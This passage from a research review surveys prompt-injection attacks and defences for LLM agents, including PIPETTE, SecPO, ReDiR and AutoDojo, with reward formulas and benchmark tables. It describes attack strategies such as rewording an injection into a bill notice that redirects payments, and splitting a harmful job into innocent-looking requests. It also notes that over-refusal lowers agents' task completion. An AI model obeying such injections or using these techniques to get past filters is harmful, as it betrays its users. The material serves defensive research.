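Part of the gap may come from over-refusal. Without attacks, the original Qwen agent completed 61.9% of AgentDojo's tasks. Reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks lowered this only to 60.8%, while reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's lowered it to 54.6%. An agent that completes fewer tasks also has fewer chances to carry out an injected one. Imitation gave lower hijacking rates, but Llama's completion rate fell from 40.2% to about 16% with either collection.

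### How PIPETTE recognises a new strategy

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith's extra attacks were mostly old tricks applied to more tasks. To check this, they needed a measure that ignores wording. It works like this:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. Another model turns each description into an embedding.
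3. An algorithm finds 32 common components, which the paper calls strategy primitives, such that a mixture of a few of them comes close to each description. One component, for example, is the pretence that the user's task is already finished.
4. For a new attack, the algorithm finds the components that best match its description, and a language model grades how fully they explain the attack. The result is an Explainability Score (ES) from 0, for an entirely new strategy, to 1, for a familiar one.

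In symbols, step 3 minimises

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α · Σ|Γ|

where the columns of X are the embedded descriptions, D contains the components and Γ says how much of each component goes into each description. The second term penalises mixtures of many components.

He and colleagues scored how well the strategies in each collection explained the fixed attack from their AgentDojo test. If an attacker kept finding useful strategies, its score should rise as its collection grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped rising after about the first 50 steps. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60 and 0.77. These results support their explanation, though the score measures coverage of only one unfamiliar attack. PIPETTE also drew three times as many task combinations per step as the other two, which may have raised its score.

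### Paying the attacker for variety

PIPETTE's attacker gets the usual reward of 1 for a successful attack, a small reward for following the format, and a coverage reward of

success × (1 − ES)

A successful attack with a score of 0.2 therefore receives a reward of 0.8, and a failed attack receives nothing, however original it is. PIPETTE rebuilds the list of strategies every 25 steps but keeps the old records, so the attacker can't gain by reusing an earlier trick. It saves only the strategies of old attackers, whereas ARLAS saves the attackers themselves.

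PIPETTE normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does, so the attacker can still learn which successes were new when every attack in a group succeeds. This works less well when only one attack succeeds. The coverage reward is then positive for that attack and zero for the rest, and dividing by the standard deviation removes its size. A coverage reward of 0.1 therefore gives the same advantage as a reward of 1. I expect this to matter most against strong defences, where groups with more than one success are rare. Only about 12% of PIPETTE's attempts against Llama succeeded, compared with 46% against Qwen.

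### Training the defender on the collection

The agent first learns to check, in its written reasoning, whether the latest tool output contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. It learns this from 384 examples written by the original model, so it doesn't need a stronger teacher model. It then trains with reinforcement learning on a set of tasks, a quarter of which contain no attacks.

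The main reward is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task without carrying out the injected one, and 0 otherwise. As in ARLAS, an agent that gives up scores the same as one that obeys the attacker, and the score doesn't show which step went wrong. PIPETTE therefore adds a signal for each token. The model looks again at what it wrote and calculates how likely each token would have been under two different instructions:

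log [π(token | told to ignore the injection) / π(token | told to obey it)]

Suppose the hotel agent reads a poisoned review and starts to open the email tool. If the token that starts the tool call has a probability of 0.02 under the first instruction and 0.40 under the second, the logarithm of the ratio is about −3. PIPETTE subtracts the batch average, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and multiplies it by 0.1. If the average is zero, the token's advantage falls by 0.2, while neutral tokens in the same run are unaffected.

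He and colleagues added these parts one at a time to the Qwen agent, using PIPETTE's attacks throughout. The table gives results against the fixed attack.

| Training | ASR | Completed under attack | Completed when not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Main reward only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With the checks and token signal | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

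Most of the fall in attack success came from ordinary reinforcement learning. The checks mainly helped the agent keep working under attack. The token signal helped most clearly on tasks without attacks, where the agent completed only four more out of 97.

The fixed attack makes the agent look safer than it is. Training with the main reward alone resulted in an ASR of 3.6% in this table, but 20% in the earlier test, which included attackers that revised their injections.

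### PIPETTE on unseen benchmarks

The next table shows the full system's results on the same 40 AgentDojo combinations against the two attacks that revise their injections. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight OpenAI model that had already learned to rank instructions by their source.

| Agent | Defence | ASR, TAP | ASR, genetic search | Completed under genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
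| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 97.5% |
| | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 92.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Its original training | 50.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 82.5% |

These are large reductions with little loss of usefulness. But a model with only four billion parameters wrote the attacks, and a stronger one might find more weaknesses. He and colleagues chose combinations that had already fooled an undefended Qwen agent, so the rates apply to known weak spots rather than typical use.

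AgentDojo is also fairly similar to the training environment, AgentDyn, which extends it. The two share tools for email, calendars, banking and files, though not individual tasks. Agent Security Bench (ASB), a separate benchmark, gives better evidence of transfer to a new environment. PIPETTE reduced the average success rate of five fixed attacks on ASB from 21.4% to 0.6% for Qwen3.6 27B and from 22.3% to 1.8% for GPT-OSS-20B. Nobody tested the agents on ASB against the attacks that revise their injections. Each agent also trained on attacks found against its own original version, so the tests don't show whether training on one agent's collection of attacks would protect another agent.

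### Would a defender that learns prevent the narrowing?

PIPETTE finishes collecting attacks before the defender starts to learn, which makes it static adversarial training. PISmith doesn't train a defender at all. Their results show that an attacker can narrow its range of attacks when the target is fixed. In self-play, however, the defender should learn to resist an attack that keeps being repeated, which would force the attacker to find another.

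Two studies of chat models suggest that this may only delay the problem. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a Qwen attacker with GRPO and updated the defender after every second attacker update. In three runs, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request fell to 61–63% of its starting value, while the share of groups with a learning signal rose from 39% to 89%. A rise in that share isn't a reliable sign of healthy training, because it can mean that the attacker has settled on something that works.

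The follow-up, reported in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared a frozen defender with one that learned. After 12 updates, the attacker facing the frozen defender kept 50% of its original spread, compared with 89% for the attacker facing the learning defender. After 24 updates, the figures were 52% and 55%. From the first update onwards, successful attacks were more alike than attacks overall, and new attacks that resembled earlier successful ones worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others. Both patterns would push GRPO towards a narrower set of attacks, whether or not the defender learns.

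The length of the delay is uncertain because there was only one run of each kind, and the two already differed before the first defender update. The defender also learned little. Each update took about 12 small steps, and 57% to 65% of the attacks still worked at the end, so the attacker had no strong incentive to move away from the approach it used most. A defender that learned faster might do more to keep the attacks varied.

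A faster defender brings back the problem that PISmith addresses. He and colleagues expect that a second round of PIPETTE, training a fresh attacker against the hardened agent, might produce too few successes to learn from. Self-play may therefore need PISmith's methods to find the first successes and a reward like PIPETTE's to stop the attacker from repeating them. PIPETTE already borrows the entropy bonus, but nobody has tested the combination over several rounds with a defender that keeps learning.

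### What each measure of variety misses

Diversity measures based on wording are the easiest for an attacker to satisfy without finding new attacks. In Tava's follow-up, the overlap of three-word phrases barely changed during training, even though more than 80% of the final attacks against the learning defender began with the same four words. RL-Hammer rewarded its attacker for differences in wording and embeddings, and the attacker responded by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text.

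Embedding distance is meant to capture differences in meaning, but it also reflects the hotel's name and the length of the message. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the attacker facing the learning defender had kept 68% of its spread instead of 55%. In one of the earlier runs, the attacker's diversity fell when measured by embedding distance but rose when measured by how evenly it used broad strategies.

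Counting strategies comes closer to what a defender needs, but the count depends on labels from a language model grader, which He et al. haven't checked against human judgements. Two strategies with different descriptions may also exploit the same weakness, in which case a defender gains little from seeing both.

*GPT-Red* measures the variety of attacks without labels by checking whether an attack that beats one defender fails against others. But an attacker with nine tricks, one for each of nine defenders, would score as highly varied even though each defender only ever saw one trick. An attack may also fail to transfer just because the second defender is stronger.

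A more direct test is to train a defender on a collection of attacks and see how well it resists different attacks, as the PIPETTE experiment did. This measures the benefit that variety is supposed to bring, but each collection requires a full training run, so the test can't serve as a reward while the attacker is learning.

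## SecPO, ReDiR and AutoDojo: transfer without self-play, and tests with adaptive attackers

PIPETTE's agents and GPT-5.6 both learned from finished collections of attacks that a trained attacker had written. Two other systems use no trained attacker. SecPO, from the University of California, Berkeley (October 2026), has an ordinary language model search for injections while the defender trains. ReDiR, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the Nara Institute (August 2026), trains on a fixed set of tasks. Nobody has run either system and a self-play agent through the same test, so any comparison depends on how strict each system's own tests were.

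### How adaptive attacks broke the defences of 2025

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested defences against injection on fixed sets of known attacks. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, designed an attack for each of eight defences, and more than half of the attempts succeeded against every one. Later that year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and injections in the same way. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attack to 96% with a genetic search.

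Three of the 12 defences, including Meta-SecAlign, relied on training against existing attacks. Nasr and colleagues compare them to early defences for image classifiers, where training on precomputed attacks also failed. Only training that generated new attacks against the current model gave real robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it used. This supports self-play, but it equally supports searching for attacks from scratch at every training step.

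### AutoDojo: a benchmark that rewrites its injections

The attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* partly depended on people and on a lot of computing power. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to run a cheaper adaptive test automatically. For each injected goal, it works like this:

1. AutoDojo tries some existing injections on the defended agent and ranks them by how many user tasks each one hijacks.
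2. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the ranking and suggests why some injections worked and what kind of defence the agent may have.
3. It writes one new injection, usually a variation on a successful one.
4. AutoDojo tests the new injection on every user task that involves the poisoned document, then adds it to the ranking.

AutoDojo keeps the best new injection after six rounds. Gemini receives only the number of successes, with no information about which defence is in place or what the user asked for.

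The table shows results, in percent, for a GPT-4o-mini agent on 389 AgentDojo cases. The defences are ordered by their results against the fixed attack.

| Defence | How it works | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo | Completed when not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Plans from the user's request alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.3 |
| PIGuard | Deletes suspicious sentences | 0.0 | 28.0 | 43.9 |
| DRIFT | Checks actions against a plan | 2.6 | 6.4 | 49.1 |
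| ROPE | Blocks sensitive details from untrusted text | 6.4 | 4.4 | 59.6 |
| ProtectAI | Deletes suspicious sentences | 7.2 | 15.4 | 47.4 |
| Progent | Limits which tools the agent may use | 8.2 | 7.7 | 63.2 |
| DataFilter | Has a language model remove injections | 12.6 | 33.4 | 64.9 |
| Reminder | Adds a warning to tool outputs | 39.3 | 40.4 | 68.4 |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool outputs as untrusted | 51.7 | 46.8 | 59.6 |
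| Prompt Guard 2 | Deletes suspicious sentences | 54.2 | 49.4 | 63.2 |
| None | | 58.6 | 52.4 | 66.7 |

Under AutoDojo's attacks, PIGuard falls from joint first to sixth. The other nine defences keep almost the same order, but some gaps between them change a lot. ProtectAI looked slightly safer than Progent under the fixed attack, yet AutoDojo's injections beat ProtectAI twice as often as they beat Progent. Filters such as PIGuard look for text that resembles a command, so an attacker can get past them by rewording the injection. In one case, AutoDojo replaced a command with a notice on a bill that the payee's account had changed, and the agent paid the attacker. CaMeL, ROPE and Progent restrict what the agent can do, and rewording helps much less against them.

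In five rows, AutoDojo did worse than the fixed attack because it has to return a new injection even if an old one works better. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better, so the higher of the two rates is the better estimate. By that measure, DRIFT and ROPE tie at 6.4%.

The fixed attack can also make a defence look effective when the model would have resisted the attack without it. The attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. The developers' test of ARLAS on AgentDojo had the same problem.

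An agent's ASR also depends on the mix of tasks, and would probably be higher on a benchmark where the user more often leaves the choice of action to outside text, such as an online to-do list. With PIGuard in place, AutoDojo hijacked 54% of such cases, but only 17% of those in which the user specified everything. The 54% figure comes from only 24 cases, but a similar gap appeared with most of the other filters.

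None of the ten defences is an agent trained through self-play, so AutoDojo has not yet tested whether self-play makes agents robust to reworded attacks.

### SecPO's loss

SecPO tries to fix a weakness in Meta-SecAlign, which, like AdvGame, uses DPO. In each training pair, the preferred answer responds to the user's request and the rejected answer responds to the injected instruction. DPO discourages the model from moving far from the original model's behaviour on the same injected input. But the original model often obeys injections, so it is a poor reference for a safe model.

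Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, replace this reference with an ideal model that ignores every injection and otherwise behaves like the original. No such model exists, but its behaviour on the training examples is easy to work out. Faced with an injected input, it would answer as the original model answers the same input without the injection. The trainer made the injected input by adding text to a clean one, so both versions are available. The loss is

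−log σ(β · [log(π(w | injected) / π₀(w | clean)) − log(π(l | injected) / π₀(l | clean))])

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the original. In DPO, the two denominators would also use the injected input.

On any single example, SecPO and DPO push the model in the same direction but with different strength. Suppose a poisoned hotel review shifts the original model's preference towards the attacker's answer by 20, measured as a difference in log-probabilities. With β at 0.1, as in AdvGame, DPO's push starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 once training has moved the preference back by 20, which only restores the preference the model would have had without the injection. SecPO's push starts at 0.88 and is still 0.5 at that point. The two methods push equally hard when an injection doesn't shift the original model's preference, so SecPO concentrates on the injections that did shift it towards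 the attacker's answer.

In two runs on the same data, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the attacker's answer to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

### Searching for attacks during training

Meta-SecAlign also trained only on simple, prewritten injections. Chen and colleagues replaced these with injections found by search. For each of 19,157 examples, they had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite make 240 attempts against the latest checkpoint using PAIR, the attack that revises its text after each reply. They then trained on the attempt that a judge scored highest. The search took about 4.6 million attempts in total, and training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 GPUs.

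They chose a search because they consider training an attacker alongside the defender almost infeasible outside frontier laboratories. That seems too pessimistic, given the systems in earlier sections. CoER's self-play stage needed 56 GPUs, but AgentSafeEvo used only four for each player.

Chen and colleagues then reused the injections found against Llama to train a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, in seven hours on eight GPUs. They did not search for new injections against Qwen, so this second run was static adversarial training.

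### SecPO against unfamiliar attacks

The main tests used SEP, a set of text tasks with injected instructions, and three attacks that SecPO had not trained on. Two of the attacks, a genetic search and TAP, had up to 800 attempts per case. The third, PISmith, trained a new attacker against each defender and then had ten attempts per case. The last row of the table uses 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

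| Model and attack | Original | Meta-SecAlign | DPO with searched attacks | SecPO with searched attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, genetic search | 100.0 | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama, TAP | 100.0 | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama, PISmith | 98.7 | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen, genetic search | 100.0 | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen, TAP | 100.0 | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen, PISmith | 98.1 | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
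| Qwen, genetic search on AgentDojo | 81.3 | 78.8 | Not tested | 8.8 |

For Llama, most of the improvement came from the searched attacks. For Qwen, the new loss helped more against the genetic search, perhaps because the search had tailored the attacks to Llama. None of these tests included a model trained with SecPO's loss on the simple attacks, so we don't know how much the loss would help on its own.

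The AgentDojo result is good evidence of transfer to a new environment, because the training examples contained no tools. The attacker also had 800 attempts per case and could learn from its failures. Without attacks, the trained Qwen agent completed 90.7% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 89.7% before training, so its robustness did not come from completing fewer tasks. But the 8.8% attack success rate represents only 7 of the 80 pairs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 17%. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded on 9 pairs in the same test, so the two models performed about equally well.

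SecPO also depends on labels that mark untrusted text for the model. Labeling is easy when everything a tool returns is untrusted, but harder when an agent reads a folder with files from both its user and strangers.

On DTaP, a larger benchmark of agent tasks with fixed attacks, the attack success rate fell from 50.8% to 7.6%, compared with 45.9% for Meta-SecAlign. The 140 attacks that still succeeded often presented the unwanted action as a necessary part of the user's task. In 75 of the 140, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

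The searched attacks also helped a different training method, SecOPD. When Chen and colleagues used them in place of SecOPD's usual injections, the genetic search's success rate on SEP fell from 86.7% to 34.4%. A good collection of attacks can therefore help models and training methods other than the ones it was developed with. AgentSafeEvo's AgentDojo results suggest that a fixed attacker can also be enough for simple injections.

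### Unplanned robustness to images

SecPO training used only text, but Chen and colleagues also tested the trained model on instructions written on images. The attack revised these instructions up to 1,600 times. Its three goals were to steal private information, trigger a tool call and hijack an agent running on the OpenClaw software. It succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against the original Qwen model, depending on the goal, and never against the model trained with SecPO. The trained model correctly answered 95.2% of ordinary questions about the same kind of images, compared with 96.0% before training.

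Meta-SecAlign, which also trained only on text, failed 77% to 100% of the time, so text training alone doesn't explain the result. The searched attacks, the new loss or both must have made the difference, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

### ReDiR: from one tool domain to eight others

ReDiR defends against a user who splits a harmful job into requests that each look innocent. For example, two requests might each define half of a command that deletes files, and a third might join the halves and run the command. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) have the agent's model reread the whole conversation before each action and compress it into eight vectors. A small adapter, active only during this step, helps the model pick out signs of danger. The model then chooses its action using both the conversation and the vectors.

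The adapter's training data comes from the same model, which is shown each harmful job in one piece. Only the answers in which it stops safely are kept. The adapter learns to produce vectors that lead the model to the same answer when the job arrives in pieces. A KL penalty keeps the agent's behaviour on harmless tasks close to the original.

Dai and colleagues trained the adapter on 55 file-system tasks, then tested it on 295 tasks in eight other domains, including a terminal, a database, GitLab and a shopping site. They compared it with two other defences adapted on the same 55 tasks. MAGE has a second model keep notes on possible risks, and ToolShield gives the agent written lessons from trying out its tools. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

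| Agent's model | Original | ToolShield | MAGE | ReDiR | ReDiR, worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 59.0 | 51.9 | 25.4 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 41.0 | 26.1 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63.4 | 49.2 | 33.6 | 6.8 | 13.3 |

The agents stopped deliberately in 86% to 98% of cases, so the low rates don't just come from failed tool calls. ReDiR also refused none of 50 harmless tasks, but its true refusal rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%, and none of the tasks came from the five web domains.

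ReDiR's design measures transfer to new tools more cleanly than most of the self-play tests, because the tools change while the style of attack stays the same, and the original agents are vulnerable enough to leave room for improvement. ARLAS's move from BrowserGym to AgentDojo changed the tools, the attacker's goal and the attack together. CoER trained in all seven of its domains, and AdvSim2Real's browser test included no attacks. The closest comparison is OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 on adversarial coding tasks. A self-play team could copy ReDiR's design by training both players in one AgentDojo domain, then training a new attacker in each of the others.

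ReDiR's tests provide less evidence about new attacks. The ASR against AgentDojo's planted injections fell only from 20.7% to 13.1% with Qwen and from 17.1% to 11.8% with Ministral. Dai and colleagues also tried to hide the harmful request behind up to eight harmless ones. The overall ASR stayed between 7% and 10%, but on the ten file-system tasks the number of successful attacks rose from none to two or three. The harmless requests came from a fixed list, so the attacker did not learn from its failures.

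### What has changed since 2025

Some models now resist attacks that broke almost everything in 2025. The SecPO tests used a reproduction of the genetic search from *The Attacker Moves Second*. It broke GPT-5.5 in only 11.3% of cases but Gemini 3.1 Pro in 90%, so newer models are not automatically robust.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks written by people are also becoming less effective. Attacks from a public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But when the Google DeepMind team had AI agents search for injections and share notes, the agents still found some that worked, even against models that had looked robust. More capable attacking agents succeeded more often, so a low ASR may not last once better attackers are available.

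The injected goals in these tests were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so to pass, a model had to ignore the instructions because of where they came from rather than because they looked dangerous.

Adaptive tests have also become cheaper. Chen and colleagues released their version of the genetic search and estimate that 800 attempts on each of the 80 AgentDojo pairs cost less than $200. Developers of self-play agents could therefore run the same test.

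### What a fair transfer test needs

A fair test needs an attacker that the defender did not train against and that can adapt to the defender. The SecPO tests meet both conditions. In AdvSim2Real, the attacker Kimi-K3 was new to the agent but couldn't practise against it. Human attackers are also worth including. On a subset of the scenarios in *The Attacker Moves Second*, automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

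The results also need to include the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 55% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

If attempts were independent, an agent that resists 99% of them would have a 63% chance of being compromised at least once in 100 attempts. But real attempts are rarely independent, as with GPT-Red's injections. An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that every attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding on any task, or that attacks always succeed on one task in 100 and never on the rest. After 100 attempts per task, the attacker would have broken about 63% of tasks in the first case and still 1% in the second.

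SecPO's AgentDojo result looks more like the second case. Half of the successful attacks took no more than 96 of the 800 attempts. If all 80 pairs had been equally hard to break, the successes would have been spread fairly evenly over the attempts, with half coming after about the 400th. This suggests that a few pairs were much weaker than the rest, but the conclusion is tentative because there were only seven successes.

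A single ASR hides such differences. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out, for jailbreaks, that the usual measure counts a success on the first attempt the same as one on the last. *Fair ASR* (2026) gives every attack the same maximum number of calls to the target and plots the success rate at each number of calls up to that limit. The count should also include attempts made while training the attacker. PISmith had only ten attempts per case in the SecPO tests, but its attacker had already made about 15,000 attempts against each defender during training.

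Evaluations should report task success with and without attacks alongside the ASR. CaMeL stopped every attack in the AutoDojo test, but its agent completed only 26.3% of tasks when not under attack. On DTaP, Claude Opus 5.0 had a lower ASR than SecPO (2.2% vs. 7.6%) but completed fewer tasks under attack (58.2% vs. 74.5%). Which agent is better depends on how much damage a successful attack could do.

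Finally, developers need to repeat the training with several random seeds. The confidence intervals in *SecPO* account for the choice of test cases but not for variation between training runs, which Dai and colleagues don't report either. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained one version of AdvGRPO three times, its ASR on WildJailbreak had a standard deviation of 15 points. With that much variation, a ten-point gap between two defences trained once each could easily be due to chance.
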